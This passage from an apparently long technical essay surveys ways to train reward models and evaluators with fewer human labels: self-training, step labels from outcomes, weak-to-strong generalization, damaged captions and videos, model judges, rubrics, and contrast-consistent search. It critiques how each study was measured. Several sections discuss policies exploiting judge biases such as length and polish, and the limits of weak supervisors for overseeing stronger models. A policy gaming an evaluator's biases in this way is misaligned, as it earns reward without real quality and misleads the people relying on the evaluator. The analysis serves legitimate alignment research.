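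Even when active selection works, it saves labels only in training. The chosen pairs are unusually difficult or contentious, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy in normal use, and the developer still needs a separate random sample for testing. Comparing several selection rules to find the best one also requires labels.

### Letting a reward model label its own data

In self-training, a reward model trained on a few labels predicts which answer is better in many unlabelled pairs. These predictions are called pseudo-labels. The developer keeps the high-confidence ones, retrains the model on them as if they were true labels, and repeats the process.

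Huang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, follow this recipe closely. Their seed model estimates the probability that each answer is good. In the first rounds, they keep a pair if one answer scores above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. When too few pairs qualify, they instead keep pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.3, which can include pairs where both answers are good or both are bad. Training stops when neither rule yields enough pairs.

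On HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved from 56.9% accuracy with the seed labels to 68.6% after self-training. Training on all the labels gave 70.5%. The average gain over three models and four datasets was 7.9 points. On Stack Overflow questions the average gain was only 2.4 points, but the Llama 3 model had already reached 69% there with the seed labels, the same accuracy as with the full dataset.

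The headline claim is that the method needs 15% of the human labels. Going by the split in the paper's appendix, this means 15% of the 65% of each dataset set aside for reward modelling. Another 30% of each dataset was used to train the starting model to imitate preferred answers. That step also needs preference labels, so the whole pipeline uses labels for about 40% of the dataset, compared with 95% for the fully labelled version. Huang and colleagues also chose their thresholds by comparing the performance of the resulting reward models. For one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, the original labels came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

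Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R2*, apply self-training to an evaluator that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict. They use far more labels, about 1 million preference labels from public datasets plus 40,500 comparisons with human-written explanations. They train a separate model on the explained comparisons to write a justification for a given verdict on a pair. The evaluator first trains on the million labelled pairs with these justifications added, then goes through three rounds of self-training. In each round, they keep its 500,000 most confident verdicts on 750,000 new pairs, and the separate model writes justifications for them.

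The 8-billion-parameter version of GRAM-R2 scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, which tests whether evaluators notice subtle differences in quality and ignore style. A similar evaluator trained on the same million labels, without justifications or self-training, scored 79.2%. The difference can't be attributed to unlabelled data alone, because GRAM-R2 also learned from the 40,500 human explanations. A version that used the unlabelled pairs but no justifications scored 80.4%, so self-training on preference labels alone may have added only about one percentage point.

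The filter worked better when it kept 500,000 pairs per round than when it kept 300,000 or 700,000. The researchers attribute the worse results at 700,000 to noise in the less confident labels. They compared these sizes on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, the same benchmarks they use to report the main results. The benchmark labels therefore helped to choose the method's settings, so the main scores are probably a little optimistic.

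### Using unlabelled answers without pseudo-labels

The earlier *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses unlabelled data without guessing labels. It first trains a language model to write two different answers to each prompt, using 400,000 answer pairs with their preference labels removed. It then trains the model on preference labels in the usual way. The idea is that a model that has already learned what answers to a prompt look like will need fewer labelled examples to learn which ones people prefer.

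This unlabelled first stage, combined with label smoothing, raised the RewardBench score from 80.0% to 85.1% with the same labels and the same 8-billion-parameter starting model. Label smoothing trains the model towards 90% confidence in each label instead of 100%. It added only 0.7 points when used alone, so the first stage probably accounts for most of the improvement.

In another test, GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy at judging summaries with 3,000 summary labels, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. But GRAM had already trained on general preference labels. A cleaner experiment used 5,000 labelled summary comparisons. Accuracy was 56.5% with no first stage, 67.4% when the first stage used 100,000 unlabelled pairs unrelated to summaries, and 74.7% when it used 100,000 unlabelled pairs of summaries. Unlabelled data can evidently help a lot when labels are scarce, particularly if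 it comes from the task being judged.

In the first stage, GRAM learns to write both answers, which gives it no information about which is better, so it learns which answer to prefer entirely from labels. But because the model doesn't judge answers in this stage, it can't reinforce its own wrong verdicts.

### How early errors get confirmed

Suppose a seed model has learned from a handful of comparisons that longer answers are better. It labels 1,000 new pairs, and the longer answer is actually better in 800 of them. The model picks the longer answer every time with 80% confidence, so all 1,000 pairs pass a 55% confidence filter. The model is then retrained on 1,000 pairs in which the longer answer always wins, so its confidence rises towards 100% while its accuracy stays at 80%. Nothing in the pseudo-labels could reveal the mistake, because the model is as confident about the 200 wrong pairs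 as about the 800 right ones.

Self-training works better when the seed model's errors are random. If 30% of its labels are wrong at random, the retrained model can't learn a rule that reproduces the errors, and with enough pairs it will mostly learn the pattern in the correct 70%. For the same reason, randomly flipped human labels do little harm to the order of the scores.

Huang and colleagues offer a proof that their reward model never gets worse from one round to the next, provided that more than half of its confident pseudo-labels are right. That condition is too weak, because a model with 70% accuracy could train on confident labels that are only 55% accurate, with errors that follow a pattern, and end up worse than it started. In their own experiments, the second round lowered the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. A developer can check the pseudo-labels by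 having people label a random sample of the confident pairs. If 40 out of 50 pseudo-labels are right, the confident labels are about 80% accurate, give or take 11 points.

GRAM-R2 has an additional source of error because the model that writes justifications is given the verdict first, so it produces supporting arguments for wrong verdicts too. GRAM-R2 samples several justifications and keeps the one most specific to the pair and its verdict, but a specific justification can still be false.

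*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reward model can learn a preference that has no basis in correctness. Asked twice for the topic of a passage, a policy answered "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography". Both are right, but the reward model scored them 7.469 and 7.719. A simple form of self-training takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains the model to prefer the highest. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.25 means only a 56% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Training on this pair as if one answer were clearly better widens the gap, and because both answers are correct, the model can widen it only by rewarding the wording.

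Their own method, SAVE, compares each answer with a baseline, which is the reward model's prediction of the average score the current policy will get on the prompt. Answers above the baseline become positive examples and those below it negative ones. In the cinematography case the baseline was 5.375, so both answers counted as positive and training did not push the model to separate them. Early in training, a filter drops answers within 1.10 points of the baseline. This margin shrinks to zero by the halfway point, after which the filter keeps every answer.

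SAVE adds no human labels during training, but it starts from one of the Skywork reward models, which Liu and colleagues trained on their large collection of preference pairs. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3% with one policy and to 76.7% with another. Always pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring answers left the benchmark average at about 76%. Replacing the learned baseline with each group's average score lowered it to about 69%, possibly because this treats below-average answers as bad even when every answer in the group is good.

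The researchers compared settings such as learning rates and group sizes on the same six benchmarks, so those comparisons used human labels too. SAVE also can't correct an error that the original reward model makes consistently, because every new training signal comes from that model's own scores.

### Turning outcome labels into step labels

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Math-Shepherd*, estimate step labels from outcome labels. To score a step, they have a language model finish the solution from that step several times and count how many continuations reach the known answer. If 6 of 8 succeed, the step's soft label is 6/8 = 0.75. The hard label instead marks a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds. They then train a process reward model on these labels. The method doesn't require anyone to judge individual steps, but it does require a correct answer for every training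 problem.

A ten-step solution takes 80 continuations, so the method replaces human effort with computation. Training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with the step scores as the reward raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH dataset.

Eight continuations give only a rough estimate of a step's chance of success. If the true chance is 75%, the standard error is about 15 points, so a fall from 6 successes to 5 at the next step is very weak evidence of a mistake. A hard label marks a step as good if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, so a step that leads to the right answer only 10% of the time still has a 57% chance of being marked good.

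Even a perfect estimate would measure the chance of success, not whether the step is correct. In the cookie problem, nearly every continuation of the mistaken step "4 + 2" will end in the right answer, so the step scores close to 1. A mistaken step may also score high because a strong model notices the mistake and repairs it. The correct first step of a very hard problem may score 0 because the model can't finish the solution. The score also depends on which model writes the continuations: from the same step, a weak model might succeed twice in eight tries and a strong one seven times.

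The change in score from one step to the next is an estimate of the advantage, which Knox and colleagues found people's preferences may reveal. A fall from 0.75 to 0.25 suggests that something went wrong, but could also mean the solver chose a valid route that this model finds difficult. The distinction may not matter to a developer who only wants more right answers, since a step with a high chance of success is a good one to continue from, but it matters a great deal for an evaluator meant to find faulty reasoning. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that labels from continuations generally produced worse process reward models than labels from people or a language-model judge. They therefore kept only the examples where the continuations and the judge agreed.

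Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid sampling continuations altogether. They start with two copies of a language model. One copy, q₀, stays fixed, and the other, q, trains on outcome labels. The score of a whole solution y is

r(y) = β ln(q(y) / q₀(y)),

where β sets the scale. In one version, sigmoid(r) is the predicted probability that the solution is correct, and training fits it to the outcome labels. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each piece, so the logarithm splits the score into one part per step. These parts are called implicit process rewards.

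Suppose a solution has three steps, β = 1, and q gives the first step 1.5 times the probability that q₀ does, the second 0.2 times and the third 1.2 times. The step rewards are the logarithms of these ratios: 0.41, −1.61 and 0.18. Their sum is −1.02, which corresponds to a 26% chance that the solution is correct. The second step is the only one that lowers the total.

This score is also a forecast. The ratio q/q₀ for a partial solution equals the average of the same ratio over all the ways q₀ might complete it:

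q(partial) / q₀(partial) = average of exp(r(completed) / β).

The score so far therefore depends on how well the possible endings score, with the best endings counting most. A wrong step that usually leads to the right answer can still earn a high implicit reward. Outcome labels also train only the total score, so an imperfect model may penalize a step after the one containing the mistake.

Yuan and colleagues report that their evaluator, trained on less than 1/38 of the data, beat one built in the style of Math-Shepherd. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) then updated the evaluator during reinforcement learning, using fresh outcome labels on the policy's own solutions. Their method, PRIME, needs no step labels but does need a way to check every final answer.

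PRIME did poorly where no such check existed. In the SAVE experiments, Wang and colleagues used it to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on open-ended instructions. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, fell from 50.0% to 43.4%, whereas training with an ordinary reward model raised it to 51.7%. They attribute the failure to these tasks having no clear right and wrong outcomes, and so no reliable signal to divide into step rewards.

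### Labels from easier tasks and weaker labellers

When people can't label hard tasks, a developer can train an evaluator on easier ones and hope it generalizes. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried this with the MATH dataset, which has five levels of difficulty. They trained evaluators with human supervision on levels 1 to 3 and used them on levels 4 and 5. The policies that wrote the solutions also had no human supervision on levels 4 and 5.

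The evaluators generalized to hard problems better than the policies did. On a 500-problem test covering all difficulty levels, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% when the evaluator chose among 1,024 sampled solutions to each problem. Reinforcement learning with such an evaluator brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 34.0%. These models are old and their scores are low by current standards, but the gap between judging and solving makes the approach interesting. The experiment used human labels on the easy problems and human ratings of difficulty. Testing also required correct answers to the hard problems, which a developer working beyond human ability would not have.

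Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, kept the task the same and weakened the labeller. They trained a small model on human labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for a person supervising a more capable system. To measure success, they used the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − weak labeller) / (ceiling − weak labeller),

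where the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model when it trains on the original human labels. If the weak labeller scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 62%, then the PGR is 10%.

PGR was also usually about 10% for reward models trained on ChatGPT comparison data, and almost never passed 20%. Students did much better on standard language-understanding tasks. First training the large model on the comparison answers, without their preference labels, raised the PGR for reward models by roughly 10 to 20 points. This step resembles the first stage of GRAM. Also stopping training at the best moment brought PGR to 30–40%, but the researchers used ground-truth labels to find that moment and described this as cheating.

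A student can outperform its labeller if it already understands the task well and needs the labels mainly to identify what to do. The labeller's scattered errors are then hard to imitate. Errors that follow a pattern are easier to learn, and a capable student can learn them very well, much as a self-trained reward model learns its own bias.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) examines how much models' mistakes overlap. A student model trained on weak labels gained more when it and the labeller knew different things. Models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable. The experiments did not train reward models on preferences, so the results apply here only by analogy. They suggest that a developer should look at which mistakes a labeller makes as well as how many.

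Recent work on evaluators that reason before judging is more encouraging about transfer between tasks. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had a model write step-by-step checks of mathematical solutions and kept only the checks whose verdicts matched human step labels. This took about 1% of the labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. The resulting evaluator beat conventional ones trained on the full set by 8 points on science questions and 4.5 points on programming questions. The human labels covered only mathematics, so the skill of checking steps seems to have carried over.

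A small model can also produce more useful training data than a large one if it has learned from good human examples. In one GRAM-R2 experiment, Wang and colleagues gave several models 100,000 pairs with their preference labels and had each model write justifications for training an evaluator. The evaluator trained on justifications from DeepSeek-R1, which was prompted without extra training, scored 66.2% on RM-Bench. The one trained on justifications from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had trained on the human explanations, scored 72.6%. Increasing the size of the justification writer from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters, with both trained the same way, added only half a point.

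## Replacing human labels with constructed pairs and model judgments

A developer with no preference labels can still produce comparisons by damaging a good output, so that the original is better by construction, or by asking a language model which of two outputs is better. People still have to decide what counts as damage or what the model should look for.

### Damaged captions

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds an evaluator of image descriptions from damaged captions. A program changes a fact in each caption from PixMo, a public dataset of captioned images. For example, "Two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence", which should score lower for the same image. The program also makes cruder changes, such as dropping sentences, splicing in the end of another caption, or substituting the caption of a different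 image. It produces 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

The evaluator reads each caption with Qwen3-VL, a language model that also takes images. The model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every word as a long list of numbers. The researchers froze the model, so that training couldn't change it, and picked one layer partway up the stack. Averaging that layer's numbers over the words of the caption gives a vector h, and the score is

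score = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Training adjusts only the weights w, known as a linear head. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, has 2,048 of these weights. The Bradley–Terry loss is computed on batches of eight pairs, comparing each original with all eight damaged captions in its batch.

Li and colleagues used preference labels only to choose the layer. They briefly trained a head on every layer and chose the layer whose head scored best on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled comparisons. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the chosen layer beat the last layer by 5.8 points, while no change to the training settings moved the benchmark score by more than 1.4 points. The method also needs a large supply of accurate captions written by people, though nobody has to compare them.

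The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, which was not used to choose the layer. GPT-4o's published score is 65.8%, but that model dates from 2024, so a comparison with the Qwen model itself is more informative. On a third benchmark, the same 32-billion-parameter model scored 64.6% when prompted as a judge, while the linear head scored 59.9%. The head needs much less compute because the model processes each answer once and generates no text, but it seems to recover only part of the model's existing ability to judge answers.

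### Why the choice of damage sets the reward

One experiment in the paper trained two heads on different parts of the same data. It ranked the pairs by how much each edit changed the score from CLIP, an older model that rates how well a text matches an image. One head trained on the quarter of edits that changed the score least, and the other on the quarter that changed it most. The two heads scored about the same on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench (59.7% and 60.3%). But on the VL-RewardBench questions about hallucination, where one answer describes something that isn't in the image, one head scored 72.0% and the other 78.4%. The head that did worse on hallucination did better on reasoning questions, scoring 63.4% to the other's 56.8%.

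A gap of 6.4 points on 749 hallucination questions is larger than chance would usually produce. The reasoning gap is less certain because it comes from only 317 questions.

Two heads can tie in this way even if they reward different things. Suppose the frozen model represents a caption with two numbers, one for how well its colours match the image and one for how well its counts match. If every edit changes a colour, the original and damaged captions differ only in the colour number, so training puts weight only on colours. If every edit changes a count, training puts weight only on counts. On a benchmark where half the errors are wrong colours and half are wrong counts, each head gets one half right and performs at chance on the other, so both score 75%.

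Li and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the simplest case, where training penalises large weights equally, the best weights satisfy

w = c × average of p(d) d.

Here d is the original's vector h minus the damaged caption's, p(d) is the probability the head gives to the damaged caption winning, and c is a constant that depends on the training settings. The weights are therefore an average of the differences the edits created, and pairs that the head already finds easy count for little. Changing the mix of edits changes the average, and so changes the reward. (Their actual training algorithm doesn't minimise exactly this objective, so the formula explains the direction of the effect but doesn't predict its size.)

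They also work out roughly what an evaluator with unlimited flexibility would learn from damaged captions:

score = c′ ln(p(caption | image) / q(caption | image)) + constant,

where p is how likely the caption is as an original, q is how likely the damaging process is to produce it, and c′ sets the scale. A high score means that a caption doesn't look like the product of this particular damage, which is different from meaning that it is accurate.

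This explains several of the failures they saw. A model trained only on captions swapped between images reached 99% accuracy at that task but did slightly worse than an untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench. Telling a caption about horses from one about pizza requires only knowing the topic, which doesn't help to detect an inaccurate caption about horses. In another test, the researchers skipped the edits and trained a head to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. It scored 36.0%, well below chance. The head had apparently learned to recognise human writing, which didn't help on a benchmark where models wrote both answers.

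Caption length also caused problems, because the damaged captions were on average about 5% shorter than the originals and the training objective did not discourage the heads from using this difference. In a benchmark category where length largely determines the score, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 99.8% and the 8-billion-parameter version 18.7%. This one category put the smaller model ahead overall, 70.8% to 65.9%, although the larger model led on the main categories, 65.8% to 60.2%.

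None of these benchmark scores predicted how well a head would choose among a policy's own answers. The heads spotted a planted error at least 93% of the time when shown a caption and its edited copy, but when they picked the best of 16 captions written by a policy, the chosen captions contained about as many hallucinations as the policy's default caption.

To fix this, Li and colleagues retrained the head on 3,462 pairs of right and wrong outputs from the policies themselves. The rate of captions with hallucinated objects fell by 5.1 points, but accuracy on VL-RewardBench dropped to 61.5%, from 66.9% for the original 2-billion-parameter head. The automatic checks used in the retraining rely on a lot of human work. About 70% of the pairs came from questions with known answers. The rest came from CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with the objects people have annotated in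 the image. Li and colleagues also used CHAIR to measure the fall in hallucinations, so the head may partly have learned which objects CHAIR looks for.

### Changing one thing in a video

*IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to generated videos. It pairs a video with a counterpart made worse in a known way, using eight kinds of intervention. One cuts the video into six segments and shuffles them. Others make the motion stutter, regenerate the video after changing one attribute in the prompt, or use a weaker generator.

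Raters checked each kind of intervention once, by comparing 45 pairs, instead of labelling every pair. They agreed with the intended order on 347 of 360 pairs (96.4%). Agreement was lowest, at 84%, for videos generated with fewer processing steps. On shuffled videos, raters were right every time, while the best existing reward model was right 60.8% of the time.

The researchers then trained a reward model on 160,000 of these pairs. They compared it with VideoReward, which has the same architecture and base model but was trained on a larger set of human preferences. They also continued training VideoReward on the intervention pairs. The table gives each model's accuracy on four benchmarks of human judgments.

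| Benchmark | Comparisons | Interventions only | Human labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBench-2.0 | 11,029 | 60.1% | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 20,997 | 71.5% | 73.2% | 73.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | 1,270 | 67.9% | 69.9% | 68.2% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 116 | 61.2% | 66.4% | 69.0% |

The model trained only on interventions won by 3.8 points on one benchmark and lost on the other three. The loss on MJ-Bench-Video amounts to about six comparisons, so it could easily be chance. VideoReward had an advantage on VideoGen-RewardBench because it was trained on videos from the same generators.

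That advantage may be bigger than it sounds, because some generators are much better than others and a reward model can score well by recognising which generator made a video. Li and colleagues predicted the human preference in each comparison from the names of the two generators alone. This was right 74.1% to 78.2% of the time on the three benchmarks they tested, and beat VideoReward on all of them.

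VideoReward may have learned this shortcut. On VBench-2.0, it overrated the two generators in its training data and underrated the other two. For example, people preferred Sora's videos in 61.9% of comparisons, but VideoReward preferred them in only 47.9%. With only four generators, a pattern like this would appear by chance one time in eight. The shortcut would be useless for training a video generator, because the videos being compared would all come from the same policy. Five of the eight interventions avoid it by using the same generator for both videos, and leaving out the other three lowered the new model's scores by at most 1.9 points on the benchmarks where the researchers tested this.

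They also used the reward models to train a video generator. Raters preferred the results of the interventions-only reward to those of VideoReward in 56.2% of 240 judgments, three on each of 80 prompts. Even if all 240 were independent, a 95% interval would extend down to about 50%. Automatic scores on VBench-2.0 were also close, at 49.8 and 49.0. The version trained on both kinds of data reached 51.5, but its lead over VideoReward disappears if one of the benchmark's 18 dimensions is left out. Constructed pairs seem to have done about as well here as human preferences, which is impressive for a method that needed only a few hundred human judgments to check its labels.

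### The next lines of a web page

In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) take comparisons from ordinary web text, without anyone having to label or edit it. They cut passages of mathematical text in two and train a reward model to score each passage's true continuation above those of the other passages in the batch. A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons.

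On RewardBench 2, this raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by up to 7.7 points, to about 36%, compared with 25% for picking at random among four answers. The gain is the peak reached during training, so the benchmark's labels effectively determined the stopping point.

The wrong continuations have to be plausible for this to work. Cutting passages anywhere, even mid-sentence, gave the full 7.7 points, while cutting only between sentences gave 0.8. Fan and colleagues think this is because cutting anywhere keeps neighbouring pieces of the same document in a batch, so the wrong continuations are often about the right topic. This fits the caption results, where swapping captions between unrelated images taught the model little more than topics.

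Most of the improvement in a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy trained on the MATH dataset did not depend on the reward model learning preferences from web text. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model trained on web text, the policy's accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0%, about the same as with one of the Skywork reward models, which learned from curated preference labels. With the same Qwen model before the web-text training, and with a randomly initialised scoring layer, accuracy still rose to 39.9%. The web-text training therefore added only 2.1 of the 15.2 points. With a larger policy, the untrained reward model added 0.5 points and the web-text training another 0.9, while the policy reached 46.5% with the better Skywork model, 2.8 points higher than with the web-text model.

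It isn't clear why an untrained reward model helps so much. The policy may mostly have needed practice at producing answers in the right format. A rise in accuracy during training is weak evidence that a new reward works unless someone has also run a control, such as training with an untrained reward model.

### Asking a model for the verdict

Constructed pairs cover only the faults that a developer knows how to create. Changing the colour of a fence is easy, but no simple program can make advice slightly less tactful. A language model can at least try to judge directly which of two pieces of advice is more tactful.

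Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) popularized this approach in *Constitutional AI*. They showed a language model two answers and a principle written by people, such as choosing the less harmful answer. The model's probability of choosing each answer became the preference label. These labels covered only harmlessness; for helpfulness, the reward model trained on about 135,000 human comparisons. Crowdworkers found the resulting policy less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than earlier ones trained on human harmlessness labels. A short list of principles and the judge model's existing knowledge had replaced tens of thousands of human labels about harm.

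*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used one Llama 2 model as both policy and judge. The model was first trained on a few thousand human-written and human-ranked examples. It then wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them out of five using a written scale. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for further training. Two rounds of this raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers also more than doubled in length, and GPT-4, which judges AlpacaEval, is known to be biased toward long answers, so the win rate probably overstates the improvement.

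*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) combines model verdicts with constructed pairs. A language model writes an instruction that is similar to the original but asks for something different, then answers it. Even if that answer is well written, it should lose to a direct answer to the original instruction. The judge reasons about each pair, and the developer trains it only on the reasoning that reaches the intended verdict. Several rounds raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench. The advantage over plain self-training is that the filter removes some of the judge's mistakes, though only on the type of fault that the construction creates.

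### Writing principles and following them

A judge can also write its own criteria. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced one such judge, DeepSeek-GRM, in their paper on inference-time scaling. It reads a request and its candidate answers, writes principles for judging them, critiques the answers using those principles, and scores each answer from 1 to 10.

Principles that a model writes for itself don't always help without labels. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, GPT-4o scored 76.1% with no principles and 75.9% with its own. With only the principles that had led to the correct verdict, it scored 77.8%. A weaker model, Gemma 2, went from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and to 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filter used the correct verdicts on the test questions, so some of the gain may come from principles that hint at the answer.

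DeepSeek-GRM learns from preference labels to write principles for scoring answers. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of 1 if it gives its highest score to the answer labelled best, and −1 otherwise. The 27-billion-parameter version averaged 69.9% over four benchmarks, and 67.5% when trained without writing principles. A Bradley–Terry model trained on compatible parts of the same data averaged 68.6%, but it was much better at picking out correct answers to checkable questions, scoring 66.7% against DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8%.

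DeepSeek-GRM's output varies between attempts, so its scores can be combined. Adding up the scores from 32 attempts raised the average to 71.0%. Using a second reward model to discard the less reliable attempts raised it to 72.8%, but that model, like DeepSeek-GRM, needed correct verdicts for training. The method uses preference labels to train a more flexible judge, so it shouldn't count as a way of doing without them.

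*RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses principles written by people. Its evaluator takes a principle along with the request and ranks the answers accordingly, so a developer can ask for brevity in one application and detail in another without collecting new labels. The researchers wrote 200 principles and used 150 for training. Language models scored and ranked the training answers, and an algorithm kept orderings that most of the models supported. Nobody checked these rankings by hand, but two people checked each item in the separate benchmark built from the other 50 principles.

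The 8-billion-parameter RewardAnything model scored 86.4% on RM-Bench, up from 75.0% for the Qwen model it started from. The hard questions in RM-Bench pair a correct, concise answer with a wrong but detailed one, and Yu and colleagues gave their evaluator a principle that put accuracy above length and style. This was a fair demonstration of what a principle can do, but writing that principle required knowing that detailed wrong answers could mislead the evaluator.

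### References and rubrics

A developer can also give the judge a good reference answer to compare against. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used this for open-ended requests, where no program can check the result. Models that judged their own answers with a reference improved more than models that judged without one, and more than models trained directly to imitate the references.

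A reference shows the judge what one good answer looks like, so the judge has less to work out. But the judge may mark down a good answer for differing from the reference. If the reference for the bread question recommends the freezer, a judge might penalise an answer that recommends buying smaller loaves, even though that works too.

A rubric instead lists what a good answer should contain. For the bread question, it might give 5 points for saying that starch recrystallises, 3 for not blaming dry air and 2 for recommending the freezer. The judge checks each item separately, and the reward is the points earned divided by the points available. The correct answer scores 10/10. The polished answer that blames dry air scores 2/10 if it recommends the freezer, with no points for polish. But if the developer leaves out the item about dry air, an answer that lists every possible cause can get full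 marks, and a policy may well learn to write such answers during training.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had language models write a rubric for each training prompt, guided by reference answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, the best version scored up to roughly 30% higher, in relative terms, than training on a judge's single overall rating. People contributed less directly to training than in ordinary RLHF, but they still supplied expertise through the reference answers and the test criteria. Some developers also search automatically for better rubrics or judge prompts, which requires a separate way to measure which ones are better.

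### How a judge's biases reach the policy

Researchers rarely count the preference labels used in a judge's earlier training. Constructed pairs don't avoid this hidden supervision either, since the caption heads take their input from an instruction-tuned Qwen model. In the web-text experiments, a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model reached 46.2% on RewardBench 2, while a Llama model of the same size with no instruction tuning reached 36.2%. The two models differ in other ways, but some of that gap may well come from human preference data in Qwen's earlier training.

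A policy trained on a judge's preferences can become more biased than the judge. If a judge prefers the polished wrong answer about bread to the plain correct one 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry score gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. If the policy starts out giving both answers equally often, its odds of giving the wrong answer at the RLHF optimum are e^(0.20/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty. At β = 1 the policy gives the wrong answer 55% of the time, but at β = 0.1 it does so 88% of the time. If the judge favors polish in the same way on every topic, the policy can increase its reward on all of them by becoming more polished.

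Fan and colleagues list several problems with judges, including sensitivity to the order of the answers, circular preferences, and social and stylistic biases. Some are easy to fix. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, shuffling the order turns the bias into noise, and averaging over several attempts reduces the noise. DeepSeek-GRM does both. But if a judge favours longer answers, it will do so in any order and on most attempts, so neither shuffling nor averaging will help. Using several judges helps only where their biases differ, and Goel and colleagues found that capable models' mistakes overlap, which limits the benefit. Developers can also estimate a judge's errors from a small labelled sample and correct for them statistically.

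Defenders of model judges can reply that human labels are biased too, and that a written principle is easier to inspect and change. Yu and colleagues argue that most preference datasets record which answer people chose but not why, so a reward model often learns to favor something like length instead of the real reason. They have good evidence that principles can counteract this. On the hard questions in RM-Bench, their evaluator, RewardAnything, scored 20.5% when the principle mentioned only length and 82.5% when it mentioned only accuracy. Both scores came from the same evaluator, so a sentence or two of instructions outweighed any preference for length it had learned in training.

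I think this reply works for biases that somebody has noticed.

Nobody can write a principle against a bias they don't know about, and policies often learn to exploit such biases during training. These biases are also hard to detect when the evaluator is itself a model. In one case study, Yu and colleagues trained a policy using RewardAnything, a single principle and 2,000 prompts. The policy wrongly refused slightly fewer safe requests, and its answers beat those of a policy trained with a Skywork reward model. But GPT-4.1 judged the quality of the answers, and it was also one of the four models whose rankings the researchers had combined to build their benchmark. They had produced RewardAnything's training data in much the same way. If RewardAnything learned a GPT-4.1 bias from its training data, the policy would get credit for that bias in the final test.

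Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek make a more modest case for model judges. They acknowledge that automatically written principles can amplify biases in the training data, and recommend keeping people involved and using the judge to extend human oversight. This means people still have to label some of the policy's outputs, especially those the judge scores highest.

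## Finding labels by their coherence inside a pretrained model

A pretrained language model has been trained only to predict text, not yet on instructions, preferences or checked answers. A model that can tell good answers from bad ones is better at predicting a maths textbook or an argument about manners, so a pretrained model may already have much of the knowledge an evaluator needs. Several methods try to extract this knowledge without labelled data by searching for a set of labels that are consistent with one another. But many incorrect sets of labels are also consistent, including the judgements of someone whose opinions are coherent but mistaken.

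### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS takes yes-or-no questions and answers each one both ways. For example, "Does bread go stale faster in the fridge? Yes" and the same question with "No" form a contrast pair, in which exactly one text is true. CCS runs the language model on both texts and records the activations (the numbers that one of the model's layers produces) at the last word. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" text, and the average "No" activations from those of each "No" text. Without this step, the most obvious difference between the activations in every pair would come from the last word.

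A probe, which is a small model that reads activations, turns each text's activations into a probability of being true. It uses a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid. If the "Yes" text gets p₊ and the "No" text gets p₋, the loss for the pair is

loss = (p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. Training finds the weights with the lowest average loss over all the pairs.

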